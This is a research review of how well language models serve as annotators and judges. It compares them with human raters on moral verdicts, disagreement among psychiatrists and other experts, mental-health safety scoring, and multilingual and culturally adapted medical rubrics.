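An independent expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the human annotators had, and mostly sided with the models. One such post asked whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator had marked it as moral, while Claude found care, fairness and authority. But the guidelines for the Twitter annotators warned against speculating about what an author meant, and the models' short prompt had no such warning, so the models and the annotators may have had different thresholds for marking a post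 as moral. The expert also reviewed only posts where the models had flagged more, so the review could not show what the models had missed.

It also matters whose labels are used as the reference. In a small test that its author calls preliminary, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight to liberal foundations and less to conservative ones than a representative US sample did.

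### Comparisons with ethicists and philosophers

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times. Raters, including 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, judged replies to 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, without knowing who had written which reply. Across all groups, usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two sources.

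When they had to choose, the experts preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. Only 11 experts took part in that comparison, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the result doesn't establish which advice experts prefer. A usefulness rating also doesn't show whether GPT-4 and Appiah recommended the same thing. Style is another problem in such studies, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains an earlier study's result. Meincke and colleagues tried to limit the influence of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

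In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that 586 lay raters rated professional philosophers' answers to moral scenarios no better than selected answers from other lay people. Either the philosophers' training made little difference on everyday dilemmas, or the raters couldn't see the difference.

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. When two experts judged whether the same answers met the criteria, their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. The best model judge, GPT-5, had a macro F1 of 0.775 against one expert's labels in its worst category. When two raters mark criteria as met equally often, macro F1 is (1 + κ) / 2, so the experts' kappa corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.875. GPT-5 was therefore probably less reliable than a second expert, although using its worst category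 exaggerates the gap.

Leading models' answers met only about 60% to 75% of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that no single answer would cover everything relevant. They instead had models write criteria, as the philosophers had done, and found that frontier models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists.

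This is a fairer comparison, but the check may be too generous. Mistral 7B captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it is a far smaller model. Small models may contain nearly as much knowledge of ethics as large ones, or a model judge may have given credit for criteria general enough to fit almost any dilemma. Scoring each list against the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma would have helped separate these explanations. The models' additional criteria were most often about practical wisdom and framing, while the points that only philosophers made were more often about effects on careers, institutions and relationships.

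### Leaning towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Models' moral verdicts sometimes err in a consistent direction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. All except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a person is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" whether asked if the person should leave the call or stay on it.

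When a model annotator leans towards answering "no", its labels depend on how the question is worded. It will mark too many actions as unacceptable when asked whether they are acceptable, and too few as wrong when asked whether they are wrong.

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that further experiments traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If so, new models trained on such verdicts could learn a side effect of earlier alignment training as though it were a moral view.

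The lean towards inaction is not universal. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet chose to flip the switch in a trolley problem with three options, while the largest group of people chose to do nothing. Formatting can also affect verdicts. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". This sensitivity might explain why Gemma 12B matched people on only 50.5% of Machidon's utilitarian items, where the answers were option A or option B, but that study did not test this.

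### Verdicts as training labels in new situations

Published moral scenarios make the annotator's task easier by leaving out irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what matters. Kilov and colleagues first tested six models on 12 published scenarios, and lay raters judged all six as good as or better than lay people at picking out the morally relevant features. On 12 new scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three of the models did worse than lay people. Raters preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the lay ones about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones (percentages converted from the study's statistical scores).

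The drop is modest, and the lay answers and the raters also changed between the two tests. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not significantly worse than lay people on the new scenarios. These models are old, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion after adding irrelevant detail to scenarios for eight models. That test measured whether a model's list of relevant features stayed similar when the detail was added. It did not compare the model's list with people's lists, so a model that overlooked the same consideration both times would pass.

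Model verdicts are a reasonable substitute for a lay majority on short, familiar cases, where frontier models differ from it about one time in nine. This doesn't justify using them unchecked for situations unlike those researchers have tested. A reward model trained on verdicts alone has to infer which features made an action wrong, and in familiar cases harm, disrespect and broken promises often occur together. Even if nearly all the labels are correct, the reward model may be unable to tell these considerations apart.

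Developers can reduce the risk by having people label new cases in which the considerations conflict, such as a harmless broken promise or a respectful lie. They can also ask the model each question in both directions, with the options in both orders, and send any item with contradictory answers to people. Adding more frontier models to the vote would help less, since they tend to give the same reasons.

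## Interviews and questionnaires with experts who disagree

Agreement figures show how far annotators differ but not why, so two research teams asked the annotators for their reasons. One team interviewed three psychiatrists who had scored the same chatbot answers, and the other sent questionnaires to nine people who had scored business proposals. Both teams concluded that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in professional judgment rather than careless labelling, but their data support only part of that conclusion.

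### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 mental-health prompts covering ten risks, such as a model supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with a delusion. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. The psychiatrists who scored the answers first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where their scores differed. They then separately scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

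| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score: A | Mean score: B | Mean score: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
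| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight intraclass correlations count as poor. However, the chatbots' answers may have been too similar for the correlations to be much higher, because the intraclass correlation falls when the rated items differ little. On the two harm scales, each psychiatrist's average rating was close to 4 or higher, which suggests that the chatbots gave few dangerous answers.

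On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed mainly about how high the scores should be. The intraclass correlation is slightly positive, so they ranked the answers slightly alike. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can be negative even when raters never rank two answers in opposite orders. If three people each gave every answer their own fixed score, it would be about −0.5.

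Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their figures show marginally more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide. It would be more accurate to say that they disagreed most about the gravest conditions. On average, the psychiatrists' three scores were 0.60 points from their mean for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. (Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would give 0.44, and scores of 4, 4 and 2 would give 0.89.) The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but small, and comparing categories from near the top and the very bottom of a list of ten exaggerates it.

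### Three outlooks and their average

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and did not mark down a harmless answer for missing a chance to do more. Psychiatrist B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances. A chatbot has no way to determine how isolated its user is or whom they might consult, so C wanted it to disclose explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

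C's rule explains why C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of C's harm scores is weaker. C's harm scores were the highest, and the rubric defines a 5 on both harm scales as no harm. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were safer than A and B did, but less empathetic. Jafari and colleagues instead describe C as seeing more potential harm in the answers than the others did.

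Averaging such views can produce a misleading score. For example, A might give a 4 for boundaries, and C a 2, to an answer that urges the user to see a professional and makes no diagnosis, but never mentions that it comes from an AI. The average is 3, which in the rubric describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. This answer has no disclaimer and isn't directive, so the average doesn't match what either psychiatrist saw. This split is common in the data, where C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

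Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice. In this example, the averaged label looks like a compromise but largely reflects one psychiatrist's view. Whose view it reflects depends on how the developer uses it. If A and C were the only raters, a developer who accepts only answers averaging at least 3.5 would reject all 163, as C would want. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 would accept them all, as A would want. If the developer only ranks answers, C's steady 2s have little effect and A's preferences decide most of the order.

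### When a model judge matches clinicians who disagree

A model judge can appear as reliable as a clinician because clinicians often disagree with each other. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer people seeking mental-health support. Six licensed clinicians compared its answers with the untrained model's on 100 questions. GPT-5 also judged the answers, playing 50 different patients and taking a majority vote. On overall preference, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the questions that had a clear winner, while clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues on 65.5%.

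But the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.048, barely above chance, and the judge chose the trained model every time. The published counts imply that 91 questions had a clear winner and that the trained model won 64 of them, so always choosing it gave the judge 70.3% agreement with the majority but a kappa of 0. On safety, where the clinicians agreed a little more (kappa 0.184), the judge matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the clinicians.

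Averaging experts' scores, like taking a majority label, can make a model judge look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored emotional support on three qualities: Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 for Endorse. Two model judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average on all three qualities. The judges therefore look worse than an expert on Soothe and much better on Endorse, although their kappas varied little. The researchers warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts.

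An even more generous standard is agreement with at least one expert. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer meets it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi et al., 2025) compared four model judges with three experts trained in psychiatry, using answers to 1,000 conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency with the experts on informativeness was 0.915. This figure compares average scores for nine systems, so it shows that Claude ranked the systems much as the experts did. On individual answers, its typical error was about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. All four judges overrated empathy by 0.58 to 0.82 points. Their consistency with the experts on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69, but the systems were hard to rank on safety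 because the experts' averages for them ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96.

When experts barely agree with each other, a judge that agrees with them just as often has met a low standard. The judge has to be tested on answers that clinicians agree about, and their verdicts have to vary enough that it can't score well by always giving the same one.

### Criteria that experts state and scores that they give

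If experts disagree because they apply different standards, a model might match a particular expert once it knows that person's standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts: three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. They had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. In a later questionnaire, they answered questions about their background, their criteria for each of six dimensions, and their reasons for their scores on some example proposals. The team then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, give the same scores as each expert.

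With no information about the expert, the model matched 16% of scores on average, ranging from 2% to 34% depending on the expert. Putting a few scored examples in the prompt raised the average to 27%, and fine-tuning the model on the expert's scores raised it to 33%. AlphaEdit, a method that inserts knowledge by changing a targeted part of the model, raised it to 29% when the inserted information covered only the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria reduced that average to 26%, and adding their reasoning as well reduced it to 24%. Each of these two versions did worse than background alone for seven of the nine experts and better for one.

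Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which guides their judgment but is hard to put into words. This is plausible because people who are good at a job often struggle to explain how they do it, but the experiment is a poor test of the idea.

Some of the drops are tiny. One expert's accuracy fell by 2.3 points when the team added criteria, a drop that could come from a single score out of 43. If criteria made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven falls and one rise would still occur about 7% of the time.

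The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, they may have described standards they had since adopted, or a tidier version of what they had done. When experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The published percentages are consistent with as few as eight re-scored cases, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that even a perfect description of an expert's standards would not match anything near 100% of that expert's scores. Still, none of the experts' scores moved by more than one point, while the edited model was off by two or more points 42% of the time.

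The editing method is probably the weakest part of the study. Researchers developed such methods mainly to change facts stored in a model, and a way of judging a proposal may not be stored like a fact. The team never put the criteria in the prompt, where the model could have used them while scoring. The model's size may matter too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because small models in He and colleagues' study of political events did better when their prompts contained detailed rules. The obvious next test is to put the same criteria in a much stronger model's prompt.

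Accuracy also varied greatly by dimension:

| Dimension | Accuracy before editing | Best average accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 44.5% |
| Market size | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| Need validity | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Lin and colleagues argue that an annotator can judge the top three dimensions mostly from the proposal itself, while the bottom three require outside knowledge or value judgments. Market size doesn't fit this explanation, since an annotator can rarely tell from a proposal how large its market is. Elsewhere, they list it among the dimensions that often need outside knowledge.

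The lowest figures suggest a simpler cause. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match the expert 10% of the time, so a model that matches 1.2% of the time must consistently give scores that the experts rarely give. For instance, it might rate nearly every proposal as innovative. Such an error is not evidence about tacit knowledge, and a simple adjustment to the model's scores might remove much of it.

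Psychiatrist C, by contrast, explained the rule about disclaimers in a sentence once an interviewer asked, so that rule was not tacit. There is therefore much better evidence that experts use criteria they haven't stated than that they use criteria they cannot state. The difference matters because developers can add an unstated criterion to a rubric once an expert explains it.

### Whether a better rubric would restore agreement

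The boundaries scale in the psychiatrists' rubric didn't cover some answers. A score of 2 meant that the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care when warranted. An answer that had no disclaimer but recommended professional care and did not overstep matched neither description. A seems to have scored such answers on whether they overstepped, and C on whether they had a disclaimer. Scoring overstepping and disclaimers separately would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

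The best evidence that rubrics and training help comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations after limited training. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. The model judge was far too lenient, rating 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

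The team then revised the rubric and trained the raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 new conversations on 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The published counts imply that two clinicians now differed only 17% of the time, and their alpha was 0.77. GPT-4o, as judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. When the researchers made the fairer comparison, treating GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, the group's alpha was 0.76.

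So clinicians can agree about suicide, one of the subjects that most divided the three psychiatrists. The cause of the improvement is less clear. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes it to narrower questions and a step-by-step structure, but the training and the conversations also changed, and the clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its habits and policies.

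Other work supports asking narrow questions. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, fine distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" made ratings less consistent without adding anything useful. Model judges in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* applied seven specific criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Their agreement with a human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75, although kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

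Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion could make experts conform to the group, and that settling on one answer would force someone to abandon a defensible view. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think, but a weaker one if the aim is a consistent label, as it was when a revised codebook raised agreement about Cold War advice.

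But a consistent label can hide the original dispute. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A and C could both apply that rule correctly and still disagree about whether the reminder matters, because the rubric settles that question for them. A written rule is better than an average of their ratings, because other clinicians can read it and object to it, but a high alpha does not show that they would accept it.

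The six clinicians still sometimes disagreed when using the new rubric. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of disagreements. One item on the form could move a rating from one extreme to the other. The four model judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category.

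### What three or nine experts can establish

Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified people with a shared rubric can disagree badly. A pattern as regular as C's 163 scores of 2 cannot be random error. But only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person's training or scoring habits, or tell how common the outlook is among psychiatrists. All three trained in the United States. None of them rescored any answers, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

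The evidence supports only a limited claim because it comes from nine experts who scored one kind of proposal, and from one small model that tried to imitate them. The range from 2% to 34% before any adjustment shows that a model's apparent skill depends heavily on which expert it has to match, but it doesn't show which experts are hard to match or why.

The source of a disagreement affects what a developer should do about it. In Nakamura and colleagues' political data, much of the disagreement came from particular texts that divided both specialists and models, so flagging those texts for review makes sense. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries depended mostly on who was scoring, so adding more psychiatrists would only change the mix of views in the average. For cases like this, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before scoring and keeping the scores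 for each outlook separate.

That proposal assumes that people who declare the same outlook will score alike. To test this, researchers could recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook and have them score some answers twice, a few weeks apart. If psychiatrists who share an outlook agree much more than those who don't, separate labels are worth the expense. If they disagree as often as psychiatrists with different outlooks do, the declared outlook predicts scores poorly, and training a model to follow it would be a mistake.

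## Low-resource languages and local knowledge

Trained native speakers are hardest to recruit for languages with little written material online, so researchers are most tempted to use a model as a judge in those languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined how often researchers check such judges. Its search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, found 650 papers that mention language models as judges in their title or abstract. Only 49 of them also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those used a model to judge other output. The search would have missed a paper on Hausa, for example, if it used no such term, so the real number is probably higher.

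Of the 33 papers, 23 tested the judge against people or known labels in at least one language. But according to the survey's notes on each paper, only 14 compared it with people in every language they used it in. Three did so in some of their languages, two did so only in English, and three did not specify the languages. Eight papers did not test the judge at all.

The survey mainly criticizes researchers for trusting model judges too readily. One team translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's record of agreeing with people in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, citing its general ability with languages. A third treated a model's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá.

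Fifteen of the papers used judges from a single model family, and ten of those used only GPT models. Relying on one family is riskier in a language that few models can write, because the judge is more likely to be scoring its own output, which models tend to favour.

Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight of the survey's 33 papers, and none of the papers included an Indigenous American or Pacific language. The survey covers papers up to November 2025, so most of the judges in it are well behind current models.

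### One answer in many languages

Researchers can test a judge's command of a language without help from native speakers by giving the judge the same answer in several languages and checking whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025) did this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the figures in the results table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

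These kappas make the judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and such skewed verdicts lower kappa. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 on summaries was the highest in the study, but it implies that verdicts matched only 79% of the time.

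Accuracy is easier to interpret here because rejecting a correct answer is a mistake in any language. On school mathematics, the five models accepted between 56% and 85% of the correct answers. Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts on the same answers in English barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.002). Arithmetic needs no local knowledge, so the most likely cause is weak command of Telugu, perhaps combined with weak mathematics.

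Neither larger models nor Aya Expanse, a model trained specially for many languages, did reliably better. Fu and Liu suggest a majority vote of three open models, which was more consistent than its worst member in eight of ten comparisons but more consistent than its best member in only two. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) applied the same measure to six other datasets, where its baseline judge had kappas between 0.20 and 0.55.

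These inconsistencies favor some languages over others, so they cancel out less over many answers than random errors would. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared how four prompted models and four reward models scored the same material in 23 languages. On a five-point scale, the prompted models' average scores differed by about half a point between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages that appear less on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

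The usual test of a judge cannot detect this bias, because it checks only whether the judge scores the better of two answers higher, and adding half a point to both scores does not change their order. The bias appears when developers apply one cut-off to every language. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off so that about half of all answers passed. With that cut-off, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B passed 23% of answers to safety prompts in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted that premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

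In separate tests, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B had gaps of 14 to 33 points between the languages they accepted most and least often. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges are lenient when unsure, because scores rose as the text became less predictable to the model. Language still predicted the score after they controlled for predictability, so uncertainty is only part of the explanation. The comparison has no human scores, so it cannot show whether the Ukrainian scores were too high or the English ones too low.

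### Comparisons with native speakers

Earlier comparisons with human annotators suggest that language models score too generously when used as judges. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that it leaned towards higher scores. Researchers often cite this as evidence about low-resource languages, but none of the eight, which include Czech, Chinese and Japanese, is low-resource by the survey's classification.

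*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) examined lower-resource languages, using answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 judged each item. They compared pairs of answers and scored single answers for language, content and invented facts. The team then ranked the models in each language, once from the human judgments and once from GPT-4's.

The table shows how well the two rankings matched, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The resource classes come from the survey and range from 0 (least data) to 5 (most data).

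| Language | Resource class | Rankings from pairs (tau) | Rankings from scores (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Kannada | 1 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Malayalam | 1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Odia | 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Telugu | 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Marathi | 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Punjabi | 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 3 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Tamil | 3 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

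The amount of data explains little of this. The five languages in class 1 average 0.68 on rankings from scores, about the same as Hindi, and Bengali is last despite having more data than most. Each ranking covers only 12 to 20 models and 20 prompts, so small differences between languages mean little. A model can also produce a good ranking despite bad individual verdicts. In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with native speakers about which of two answers was better but ranked the models much as they did.

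GPT-4 also called ties less often than native speakers did. When native speakers thought both answers contained invented facts, they still picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 picked one 87% of the time. GPT-4 also missed grammatical mistakes that native speakers caught.

Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) report the lowest agreement, in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. With advice from native speakers, they wrote instructions to stop GPT-4o from misgendering people in meeting summaries. Three native speakers per language then checked summaries in 27 languages, as did GPT-4o.

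| Question about the summary | Native speakers with each other (weighted kappa) | GPT-4o with their majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assume a gender that nobody stated? | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Does it get a person's gender wrong? | about 0.80, from the published average | 0.14 |
| How good is it, from 0 to 2? | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The quality result is partly an artefact of skewed scores, since native speakers gave the summaries an average of 1.7 or 1.8 out of 2. But they still agreed with one another on the same summaries at a kappa of 0.63, though this kappa was weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

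Skew does not explain the result on gender mistakes well. Native speakers found these mistakes in 26% of summaries without the instructions and 14% with them. To spot one, a judge mostly has to compare the gender given in the meeting with the pronouns and word endings in the summary, which requires reading the language rather than knowing local customs. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, native speakers found slightly more mistakes with the instructions while GPT-4o reported fewer, so a team with no human raters would have concluded that the instructions worked in all four languages.

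Later studies in the survey are more encouraging about specially trained judges. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model to judge text in six languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Urdu. It usually beat much larger models that lacked this training, but its correlation with human scores still ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. In a 2025 shared task that included human ratings of open-ended writing in 16 languages, the larger judges ranked systems much as people did but agreed with human raters only moderately on individual answers.

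### Separating language from local knowledge

A judge may read a language well without knowing the local culture of the people who speak it. The Indian study helps separate language ability from local knowledge because half of its prompts concerned local culture and the other half concerned health and finance, all in the same languages. One of the cultural prompts, in Telugu, was about why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

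| Task and prompts | Native speakers with each other (kappa) | GPT-4 with native speakers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Comparing pairs, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring single answers, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scoring single answers, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When scoring single answers, native speakers agreed with one another almost as much on culture as on health and finance, but GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 on health and finance to 0.24 on culture. A lack of local knowledge in GPT-4 would explain this. However, the native speakers also looked facts up online, while GPT-4 worked from a single prompt, so a model with a search tool might have done better.

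That leaves the gap of 0.12 on health and finance. GPT-4's generous scoring may explain more of it than weak command of the languages does, at least on average. GPT-4 nearly matched the native speakers when it compared two answers to the same kind of prompt, and it should have struggled there too if it could barely read the answers. Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi are exceptions, since GPT-4 agreed poorly with native speakers in all three even when comparing pairs.

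### A translated medical rubric in Japan

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) isolates local knowledge more cleanly, because models are trained on a great deal of Japanese text. The team started with 79 patients' consultations from HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria often assume a particular country's health system. GPT-5.5 translated everything into Japanese, then drafted a second version adapted to Japan, which physicians corrected. The team used both versions to grade answers from 18 models, with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge.

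The two versions ranked the models similarly (tau = 0.817), with 14 of the 153 pairs of models in opposite orders. The average score was only 0.027 higher with the adapted version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone looking only at the rankings would conclude that translation was good enough.

The pattern is different for verdicts on individual criteria. In 44 consultations the conversation was the same in both versions, so the judge could mark identical answers against both sets of criteria.

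| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (noise from grading twice) | 7.3% |
| Any change of wording | 17.7% |
| New translation with the same meaning | 10.7% |
| Adaptation to Japan | 25.5% |

The 17.7% figure includes this noise, rewording, and repairs to mistakes in the original criteria, so it does not measure missing local knowledge alone. The 25.5% figure for adaptations comes closer to measuring that. The team also chose the consultations to vary in how much adaptation they needed, so neither figure applies to medical rubrics in general.

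In one consultation about chest pain, originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 gave sound advice for Japan, telling the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the adapted rubric. Across all the models, none of the 54 answers met the translated criterion on calling for help, while 48 met the Japanese one. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

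The mistake came from the rubric, which lacked local knowledge, so a judge with better Japanese would have given the same verdict. If developers used the translated rubric as a reward, a model could earn nine points for giving someone in Japan a Brazilian emergency number.

With the adapted rubric, the judge seemed almost as reliable as a physician. Measured against the physicians' settled verdicts, it had a balanced F1 of 0.851, while the two physicians had 0.858 and 0.898, though their own labels had helped to settle those verdicts. The judge's kappa with the settled verdicts was 0.70, compared with 0.51 between individual physicians, but this comparison favors the judge because it uses settled verdicts only for the judge. Like the German clinical audit's results on nursing summaries, these results suggest that working outside English is not a serious handicap in a language with plenty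 of text.

Training on more text in a language can also supply local knowledge. At the smaller of two sizes, Swallow, a version of Qwen3 with extra training on Japanese, met 17 to 18 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than the original. A model with extra training on Japanese medical material gained only about one point over its original. These models were answering patients rather than judging answers, and each comparison involves only one or two pairs of models. Still, the result suggests that more training text in a language may help with both causes of disagreement.

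### Which edits needed a physician

Specialists building the Japanese rubric adopted GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Many of the adopted drafts were only alternative translations, but specialists adopted 89.5% of the drafts in which GPT-5.5 had made a substantive change.

Adopting a draft is easier than replacing it, so these rates may overstate the drafts' quality. Two other physicians therefore reviewed each criterion without knowing who had written it. At least one of them wanted changes to 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 14.1% of the plain translations.

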